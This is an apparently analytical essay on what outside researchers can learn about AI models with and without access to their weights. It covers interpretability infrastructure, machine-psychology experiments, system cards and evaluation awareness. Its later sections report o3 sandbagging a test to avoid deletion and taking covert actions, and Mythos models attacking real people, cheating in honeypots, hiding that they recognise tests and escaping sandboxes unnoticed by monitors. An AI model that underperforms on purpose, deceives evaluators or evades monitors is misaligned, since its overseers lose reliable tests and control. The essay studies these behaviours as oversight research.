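AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps, can produce that much text in one run. Moonshot designed its later open-weight model for such work. *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers, the same width as K2 and a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Storing one hidden state per layer takes 1.33 MB per token, so the activations for a full context would fill 1.4 TB, about as much space as the model's weights at four bits each. A thousand runs of that length would fill 1.4 PB.

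Experiments on agents are also harder to interpret. If a researcher patches an activation and this makes the agent open a different file, everything it reads afterwards may differ from the original run, so the researcher can no longer compare the two runs token by token. Restarting both runs from a saved point shortly before an important decision would help, but the researcher first has to find that decision. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, and a full K3 context has over a million.

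### Sharing the computers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues address the cost of GPUs by letting many researchers share one copy of a model. Their software, NNsight, works with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python, and NNsight turns it into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF. NDIF carries out the operations as the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 10, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie".

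An experiment does not permanently alter the shared model, so it cannot spoil another user's work. Researchers also don't have to wait for the weights to load. In the team's tests, activation patching on models with 3 billion or more parameters was faster on the server than on the researcher's own allocated hardware. NDIF is free to use, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 among the available models.

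Doing the calculations on the server matters because activations are slow to download. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the team's tests, downloading K2's hidden states for a billion tokens would take over five months. If a researcher only wants to know how much a patch changed the logit of one answer, the server can return a single number.

A German-led group tested a European version, eDIF, in May and June 2025. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report that 29 researchers applied and 16 took part. Users complained of slow activation downloads, and models running on several GPUs sometimes crashed. The main server had eight 48 GB GPUs, and a 70-billion-parameter model used five of them. Its 384 GB of GPU memory would not hold even the four-bit version of K2.6. A partner university's machine had eight 192 GB GPUs, enough for K2 at one byte per weight, and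 the group used it to test the large open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick.

Shared dictionaries spread the cost of training in the same way. Researchers still have to apply them to a model's activations, so anyone with a new prompt also needs access to the model. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* acknowledges that most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, and comes with databases of the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Researchers can use these to work out what a feature means, but not to see which features are active on a new prompt.

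### What money does not buy

A researcher with a large enough budget could rent the GPUs, store the activations and train the dictionaries, but someone would still have to interpret the results. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to look through 34 million features. Reviewing just the 5,600 hesitation features at two minutes each would take almost five weeks of full-time work.

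AI models can do much of this reading. McDougall and colleagues gave a model texts that activated a feature and texts that did not, and asked for an explanation. They then gave the model the explanation with a shuffled list of texts and asked which ones would activate the feature. This replaces human time with computing. If labelling a feature took 5,000 tokens at a dollar per million tokens, labelling 34 million features would cost about $170,000.

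A good score shows that the label predicts when a feature is active, at least on the test texts, but not what the model uses the feature for. *The Expert Strikes Back* similarly warns that labels for experts can leave out how a component depends on the prompt or interacts with others. It recommends treating labels as tentative and checking them with ablations and unfamiliar inputs.

Probes require much less reading, because a researcher can judge one by its error rate on new examples. But someone has to choose the question and decide what counts as a correct label. Labelling is easy for the truth of simple statements and much harder for something like an intention to deceive. The researcher also has to find a suitable unit of study, which He and colleagues list among the main difficulties with frontier models.

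AI agents could take over some of these decisions too. An agent could propose an explanation, write the NNsight code to test it, run thousands of ablations and report the few that mattered. A person could then read the report instead of the raw results. This works best when the person can check the conclusion with a simple experiment, such as removing a component and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. A report that the agent found no sign of deception is less reassuring, because the person would have to trust that the agent searched thoroughly and reported honestly, and the agent may be a version of the model under investigation.

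## Studying closed models by their behaviour

Behavioural experiments cost much less than white-box analysis and require only API access. Researchers vary a model's inputs systematically and draw conclusions from how its answers change, much as psychologists do with people. The observability argument is that psychologists' methods have little to offer anyone who can read a network's internals.

### Machine psychology

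*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta et al., 2024) uses its title as a name for the study of language models through behavioural experiments modelled on those of psychology. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to compare and improve their models' scores, whereas machine psychologists want to know how a model arrives at its answers. Interpretability researchers want to know this too, but they look for the explanation in the model's weights and activations.

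To test whether a model judges arguments by their logic or by how believable their conclusions are, a researcher could give it the argument "All birds can swim; eagles are birds; so eagles can swim". The argument is valid, so a model that follows the logic should accept it, while one that relies on plausibility should reject it. The researcher also needs a control, such as an argument of the same form with a believable conclusion, to check that the model can handle the form. Even then, a wrong answer would not prove that the model lacks the ability to follow the logic. Psychologists distinguish competence from performance because people sometimes make mistakes in sums they know how to do.

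Asking a model about itself is less informative. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that a model's answers to personality and morality questionnaires depend heavily on the prompt, so the answers describe the model under that prompt rather than in general.

The paper gives three main reasons to study behaviour directly. Users encounter a model's behaviour, so that is what ultimately matters to them. Behavioural methods also scale well, because asking a huge model a question takes a researcher no more effort than asking a small one. By contrast, behaviour is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about the weights. Finally, academics can use these methods on closed models. The first two reasons would still apply if every developer published its weights, although better interpretability tools could weaken the one about scale.

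### GPT-3 as an experimental subject

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated GPT-3 as a participant in classic psychology experiments. They used OpenAI's public API to test the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters.

"Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3" first tested the model on 12 vignettes, or short hypothetical scenarios. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat cost $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer that the ball cost 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Another vignette described four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and asked which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose A and 4. It answered six vignettes correctly and made typically human mistakes on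 the other six.

GPT-3 may have seen these famous problems during training, and small changes to them produced strange answers. When the cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. Given a garbled version of the bat-and-ball problem in which the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, it still answered that the ball cost 10 cents.

Binz and Schulz therefore turned to four tasks for which a program could generate new problems. In one, GPT-3 chose between two gambles in each of over 13,000 problems. It did better than chance but worse than people. It also showed three of six well-known human biases. For example, its choices changed when the same gamble was described as losses instead of gains.

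The horizon task is like choosing between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six free ones. A player with six choices left has more reason to try the less familiar machine, because anything they learn can help with later choices. People explore more in this case, but GPT-3 did not. GPT-3 still had lower average regret, which is the gap between the expected payouts of the better machine and the chosen one (2.72, compared with 3.24 for people). A benchmark would have recorded only GPT-3's better score, without showing that it explored differently.

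Another task tested how GPT-3 learned from rewards. The player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, and the ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30%. After choosing X, landing on Y and finding treasure, a player who only repeats rewarded actions will choose X again, whereas one who uses the rules of the game will choose Y. GPT-3 tended to switch, as a player using the rules would, though other computations could produce the same choices.

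The last task was about cause and effect. In the first structure, A causes both B and C, so seeing B makes C more likely, but switching B on by hand does not. In the second, B causes A and A causes C, so seeing B and switching it on both make C more likely. GPT-3 gave the same predictions for the two structures. Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers for the first structure were probably accidental.

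They also repeated three of the tasks with different wording. The main results mostly held, but when the wording described investment funds instead of slot machines, GPT-3 began to avoid the less familiar option. These checks make the results more convincing, though the results apply to a model that OpenAI has since retired.

### Card sorting with newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives recent models a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neuropsychologists use to assess how flexibly a person thinks. The subject sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as matching their colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning. Even a perfect subject makes some errors, because an error is the only sign that the rule has changed.

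On the easy version of the test, one model did much worse than the others:

| Model | Accuracy | Rules completed | Trials for first rule | Persisting with an old rule | Losing a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 6 | 6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 6 | 7 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% | 1 | 37.7 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

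The last two columns separate failures to give up old rules from failures to keep to correct ones, which accuracy alone would not distinguish. Grok 4.1 Fast had trouble with both. In a version where the other four models each completed eight rules, only Claude Sonnet 4 among them had either problem, and to a much smaller degree.

An outsider cannot tell from the scores whether Grok's failures came from the language model itself or from something else in xAI's service. A model's developer could investigate this by running the model without the surrounding software.

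### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues examined which scientific conclusions closed models can support. They identified three problems: versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

Results from one version of a model may not apply to another, even if both have the same name. When researchers tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised prime numbers, for example, scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases. Providers also withdraw old versions, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. To solve these problems, a provider would have to let researchers choose an exact version, keep it available and offer trustworthy assurances that it had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this.

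*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified 20,575 papers since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For 71.6% of these papers, the companies had deprecated at least one of the closed models by June 2026, and for 34.3% they had shut at least one down. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models were still available. Only 14% of mentions of closed models specified an exact version, so even when a model is still available, readers may not know which version to test.

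The credit assignment problem is that outsiders cannot separate a language model from the system around it. If the system does well at arithmetic, it may be using a calculator. The provider may also use an undisclosed method to choose tokens from the model's probabilities. Two products can even share one language model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A researcher who compared their answers to biology questions might be measuring the safeguards. Providers could solve this problem by offering the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

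Even with a stable, bare model, text alone leaves out information that researchers need. Suppose they want to know whether a model can identify which objects could replace a pillow. They could give it an unfinished sentence about a camper who forgot a pillow and filled an old sweater with something else. "Leaves" would be an unusual but physically possible ending, while "water" would not work. The researchers need to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" or "water", but its most likely answer may be neither.

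Asking the model to compare the endings also tests how well it answers questions about language. This tends to favour larger models with more fine-tuning, so researchers could overestimate closed models relative to open ones. Asking for a percentage does not solve the problem either, because a medical model could output "90% sure" for a diagnosis to which it assigned a different probability.

Michaelov and colleagues apply the three problems to different research goals:

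| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only if researchers address versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if they address versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only if they address all three problems | Yes |
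| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also require training data or code |

By this standard, closed models are currently unsuitable for most of the research machine psychologists want to do. Michaelov and colleagues recommend open-weight models wherever possible, and they think reviewers may reject papers that use closed models without justification. They also argue that impressive reported performance does not justify choosing a closed model.

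However, they make an exception for research on how people use deployed systems and on the harm those systems may cause. Many safety studies fall under this exception because they concern a particular product that millions of people use. A single transcript can prove that such a product is capable of deceiving someone, but it cannot show how often this happens or whether the next version will do the same.

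### Controls

Good experimental design can reduce some of these problems, as well as others that affect both open and closed models. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend testing many versions of each task, because a small change in wording can alter a model's answer. Researchers should also shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions, since models can favour text near the end of a prompt, and repeat each question, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

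*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) follows much of this advice. It compares people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. Each model completed the task 50 times, across ten configurations. The researchers repeated the analysis at temperature zero where the API allowed it, and let some models reason before answering.

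Fifty runs are enough to reveal common behaviours but not rare ones. If a behaviour never appears in 50 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Fifty runs of one model are also not the same as 50 participants. Binz and Schulz were unsure whether to treat GPT-3 as one participant or many, since it is a single model that learned from many people's writing.

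A model's training data may also have included descriptions of an experiment. Hagendorff and colleagues report that many human-like biases had largely disappeared from newer models by 2024. The models may have become better at reasoning, or they may have memorised the right answers. Rewording the experiments and using invented content can help distinguish these explanations.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that varies both how the prompt presents a study and what material it uses. Some prompts name the study, for example by saying that the task replicates the Asch conformity experiment, in which people went along with a group's wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Others present the same task as a routine exercise. The researchers also replace the textbook material with invented equivalents, such as strings of symbols instead of lines. If a model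 conforms only when the prompt names Asch, it is probably imitating the published result. The experiment also varies the personality assigned to the model, giving 12 combinations with 20 random seeds each. One weakness is that some words in the personality descriptions overlap with the behaviours being measured.

*CogGym* (2026) checks for memorisation by removing the title, authors and results from a published experiment and asking the model to identify it. But a model that cannot identify the experiment may still have learned what people usually do in it.

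Trying another prompt takes seconds, so researchers can easily keep trying until one gives an interesting result. If each of 20 prompts has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. Preregistration addresses this problem by having researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology that found a higher proportion of positive results in the standard literature than in studies that journals had accepted before the results were known.

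### How many researchers depend on closed models

If researchers studied behaviour mainly because their access was restricted, they would probably do so much less when they had the weights. Surveys of the literature give only indirect evidence of this, because they count which models researchers use rather than which methods.

Dong and colleagues found that 47.8% of ACL Anthology papers from 2023 to June 2026 used a closed model from one of the three companies, and 53.6% used an open-weight language model. At the three main conferences, 57–63% of papers used closed models and 69–72% used open-weight ones, so at least a quarter used both. The open-weight models were often small, with a median size of 8 billion parameters.

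*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers across the sciences that used language models. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then, 44.0% used an open-weight family. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which also covers vision and biology models, finds even more use of open weights. It reports that scientists overwhelmingly use open-weight models, but that their use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open ones.

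Access clearly matters to the many researchers who use closed models, because they cannot look inside them. Many others have weights available but may still only compare outputs, and the surveys don't report how often this happens. Developers are a better test of how much access matters, because they have full access to the strongest models and publish long accounts of how they assess them.

### What developers do with full access

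Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, includes these kinds of evidence:

| Area | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of whether the model could substitute for scarce human expertise |
| AI research | Tests of research ability, external testing and internal measures of the pace of development |
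| Cybersecurity | A suite of hacking tests and checks on the safeguards' resistance to jailbreaks |
| Harmful requests | Rates of harmless answers and unnecessary refusals, in single exchanges and longer conversations |
| Agents | Responses to malicious requests and hidden instructions, and a simulated influence campaign |

This evidence, except that on the pace of development, comes from how the model behaved in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic used its privileged access to improve the tests by running the agent tests without its production safeguards and the influence campaign with a helpful-only version of the model.

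White-box methods play a larger part in Anthropic's alignment assessments. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. The actions were visible in the model's behaviour, and the white-box analysis added information about what it represented while taking them.

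The analysis can reveal more than the model's written reasoning. *Section 4a*, an online outline of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of concealment and manipulation during such actions, even when the written reasoning gave no hint of either. An API customer would have missed these signs even with access to the full chain of thought.

Anthropic applied interpretability tools to transcripts from its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines the internal readouts for each transcript and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect an internal state, such as a belief that the situation is a test, to something the model chose to do. This method still depends on the behavioural audit to produce situations worth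 examining.

Behavioural results also influence Anthropic's overall judgements of its models. Anthropic based its announcement that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour on an automated assessment of the model's actions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

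Developers also have information about training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Besides the alignment assessment, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the current models' training. An outsider might be able to repeat some of the behavioural tests but would have to rely on Anthropic for most of this evidence.

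METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning to assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. Its own tests only supplemented its main evidence, which included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

### Why developers still test behaviour

Developers study the behaviour of their own models even though their access is not restricted, so restricted access is not the only reason AI researchers study behaviour. A model causes harm through its actions, and companies can compare actions across models more easily than internal features. White-box analysis is also expensive, and its results are hard to interpret. However, system cards may understate the importance of white-box analysis, because companies can leave internal methods out of them.

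Access has a greater effect on the quality of behavioural research. A developer can keep old versions, switch off filters and read the probability of any token, which solves or greatly reduces all three of the problems Michaelov describes. An outsider who runs the same experiment gets weaker evidence.

Developers' practice is also evidence against the observability argument's conclusion that behavioural methods are of little use for alignment. Companies that have the weights, and the computers and staff to study them, still find many of their models' faults by testing behaviour. However, OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

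Many tests in system cards resemble benchmarks more than psychology experiments, so they support behavioural testing in general more strongly than machine psychology in particular. One exception is a test of whether Claude models favour their own work. *Section 4b*, from the same outline of the Mythos Preview card, explains that Anthropic compared a model's ratings of transcripts when it was told that Claude had written them with its ratings when it was not. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while for Mythos Preview the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The experiment changes one piece of information and measures the effect on a judgement, as a psychologist might do with people. A customer could run it on any model available through an API.

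## Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model acts in them roughly as it would in ordinary use. Many recent models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, meaning that the network represents this possibility and can act on it. This awareness is verbalised if the model mentions it in its reasoning or answer, and unverbalised if only the activations show it.

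Unverbalised awareness is outsiders' best reason to ask for access to a model's internals, because it doesn't appear in transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief by O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

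A model that noticed every test but acted no differently would still give testers accurate results. Researchers therefore need to know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's actions, as well as how often it occurs. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls such consistency "evaluation invariance".

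### Demand effects in people and models

Psychologists have long dealt with participants who guess what a study is about. Some participants try to produce the result they think the experimenter wants, and others behave better because someone is watching. Psychologists call the cues behind such guesses demand characteristics. They use cover stories to hide a study's purpose, avoid telling participants which condition they are in, and ask them afterwards what they suspected. Psychologists cannot remove a participant's suspicion and run the session again, but researchers with enough access to a language model can do something close to that.

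O'Brien describes how a model's awareness that it is being tested can distort two kinds of test. In a test of dangerous abilities, the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the reasoning model o3 on chemistry, a hidden note warned that any model with a high score would be deleted. o3 worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing set. In a test of tendencies, such as whether a model will deceive its users, a model that recognises the test may act more cooperatively than it would elsewhere.

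Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *p* in situations it treats as real and *q* in situations it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, testers will observe a rate of

*m* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*

If *p* is 10%, *q* is zero and *a* is 80%, the observed rate is 2%, so 500 tests would produce about 10 failures instead of 50. A model that misbehaved 2% of the time everywhere would also produce about 10. More tests would make the estimate of *m* more precise but would not reveal *p*.

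A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing a failure on the basis that the model had reasoned that the scenario was fake. They investigated an incident during AISI's hacking tests in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's statement that it is in a test can therefore be wrong, and may not explain its behaviour.

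### Editing o3's reasoning

Apollo Research and OpenAI also measured how o3's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. They edited the reasoning that o3 had written and counted covert actions, in which a model hides or distorts information that its users need. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

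The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers removed passages from transcripts that contained them and inserted passages into transcripts that did not. If so, removal raised the rate almost exactly to that of transcripts without the passages, while insertion lowered it about halfway to that of transcripts that originally had them. Editing could have disturbed the model in other ways, but a general disturbance would not easily explain why the two edits had opposite effects. The experiment is good evidence that awareness reduced o3's covert actions, although awareness did not eliminate them, since 13.2% of the runs contained one before any passages were removed.

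For this experiment, the researchers needed o3's full reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited version of it, but not its weights or activations. Apollo Research notes that standard black-box access does not allow such editing. An ordinary API customer could not have run the experiment on o3, although anyone can run a similar experiment on an open-weight model.

A customer can still tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. A blogger did this with two Claude models in a honeypot, a scenario that tempts a model to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

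These results are tentative. The work took a couple of days, and peralice tested only the sentence that had looked most telling in an earlier study. A model may also take the sentence as a hint to behave well, which differs from recognising a test unprompted. Still, the experiment suggests that Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate on the wider set of honeypots, about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, may reflect recognising tests rather than honesty. Fable 5.2 cheated on a standard programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws.

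### Unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Neither prompts nor edited reasoning can show how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs in the activations. According to Apollo, it used probes trained on contrasting sets of prompts and an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of an online outline of the system card and unrelated to O'Brien's brief, gives the results for each turn, or model reply:

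| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Unverbalised only | 6.5% |
| Verbalised only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Apollo compares the 6.5% with the 0.8%. Including the turns with both kinds of sign brings verbalised awareness to 1.1% and all clear cases to 7.6%. In 86% of those clear cases, the text gave no indication of awareness. There are more unclear turns than clear cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17%, even if Anthropic classified every other turn correctly.

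In 0.8% of turns, the model mentioned the possibility of a test, but the internal methods found no matching sign in its activations. The methods therefore missed about eight of every eleven cases of verbalised awareness, and may have missed unverbalised cases too. Some of the remarks may instead have been mere phrasing. The outline reports about 30% more verbalised awareness than in Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes this mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model worded them.

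Rates per turn also understate how many tests are affected, because a session has several turns. Anthropic's automated audit ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, and *Section 4a*, from the same outline, reports private suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts. A 6.5% chance in each of five independent turns would also give about 29%. Turns in a real session are not independent, but the example shows why the two figures need not conflict.

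To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic inhibited the internal representations linked to it and repeated some tests. Apollo reports that this somewhat increased certain forms of misaligned behaviour in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness of graders in transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. An API customer could have counted the model's remarks about tests in any text the company chose to show, but could not have made any of the internal measurements or changes.

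### Descriptions of activations

Anthropic later published a more general version of the verbaliser, the natural-language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train its two models to make the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible, where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the one rebuilt from the written explanation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

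FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing *h̄* every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average produced an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder an error of 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their explanations left out 20–40% of the variance.

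Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Claude showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though it never verbalised any awareness. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and under 1% for conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. The 16% does not show a rise from the 6.5% found in Mythos Preview, because the two figures come from different tests and tools, and the announcement does not name the model behind the 16%. Most of the paper's case studies use Opus 4.6.

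Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check these readings against the truth, because nobody can observe what a model believes, so they checked whether the readings changed in the expected direction. Signs of awareness were more common in tests than in real use, and rewriting a test to be more realistic reduced them. These results support their conclusion that the method can detect unverbalised awareness, but are weaker evidence for the exact percentages, because an artificial scenario could prompt a description such as "constructed scenario" even if the model did not use that information. The real conversations may also have differed from the coding tests in subject and style.

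Only Anthropic could run this analysis on Claude. The company released code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models, but a customer would need Claude's activations to check the 16% figure.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and AISI's December report

Anthropic found still more awareness of being tested in Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In its audits, internal readouts linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety but gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic could measure the awareness because it had full access to the model, but outsiders still cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

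AISI tested a pre-release version of the same model. In 96% of episodes in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Considering the possibility differs from concluding that it is true, and neither shows that the model acted differently. The 96% and Anthropic's 43% therefore measure different things. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

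A customer could not have obtained the 96% figure, because AISI tested the model before release. They could look for similar remarks in whatever reasoning Anthropic shows for the released version, but if that reasoning is summarised, the summary may omit them.

AISI published the results in December 2026 as part of a wider study of monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. These monitors are often AI models that review an agent's actions and reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

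One such property is that models have to write out difficult reasoning. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being instructed to. A model that can solve a hard problem silently could presumably also recognise a test silently, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model hasn't recognised one.

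Another experiment used a monitor that saw only the model's actions. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (isolated computing environments), Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the episodes in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

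Monitoring a model's reasoning can also change what the model writes. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they were told about a monitor.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo set out its argument in a May 2026 essay with AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in Google's enclave pilot. The two organisations argue that evaluators should assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result. To detect awareness, they say, evaluators need a model's raw reasoning and activations. To counteract it, evaluators need access to any steering the developer uses to make tests seem real. Apollo and AVERI also ask for fine-tuning access and for versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They recommend that developers provide activations by default when evaluators have grounds to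 suspect awareness, even if the model rarely mentions tests. Both organisations evaluate AI systems and would benefit from the access they recommend.

The evidence doesn't show that test awareness always matters. Anthropic found no sign of it in 83% of Mythos Preview's turns, and telling Fable 5.1 about a benchmark barely affected its cheating. Assuming that awareness matters is easier to defend as a precaution, because wrongly ignoring it may lead an evaluator to approve a dangerous model, which is worse than the effort wasted if the model wasn't aware.

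Some evidence supports access to reasoning text more than access to activations. In January 2026, Apollo tested two early versions of Opus 4.6. According to a passage of the system card quoted in an online post by Ivanov, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model verbalised so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment. Access to the text let Apollo detect this problem but not solve it. Reasoning text can also expose misleading answers. In tests of whether Mythos Preview would continue an act of sabotage, AISI found that the model's outputs diverged from its reasoning in 65% of the relevant cases.

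Detecting awareness that a model never expresses in text requires reading its activations, but the tools for doing so make mistakes. Natural-language autoencoders sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods. Checking a claim about evaluation awareness is harder than checking one about a jacket, because the original text does not show what the model believed.

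The readers also come from the same family as the models they read. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the online outline, explains that the verbaliser for Mythos Preview was an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Both halves of a natural-language autoencoder start as copies of the target model, and their first training examples are summaries written by another Claude model. This shared background may help the reader interpret the activations, but it may also give both models the same blind spots. An independent evaluator with access to the activations could train a different reader and compare the results. That possibility is a better argument for outside access than any single percentage.

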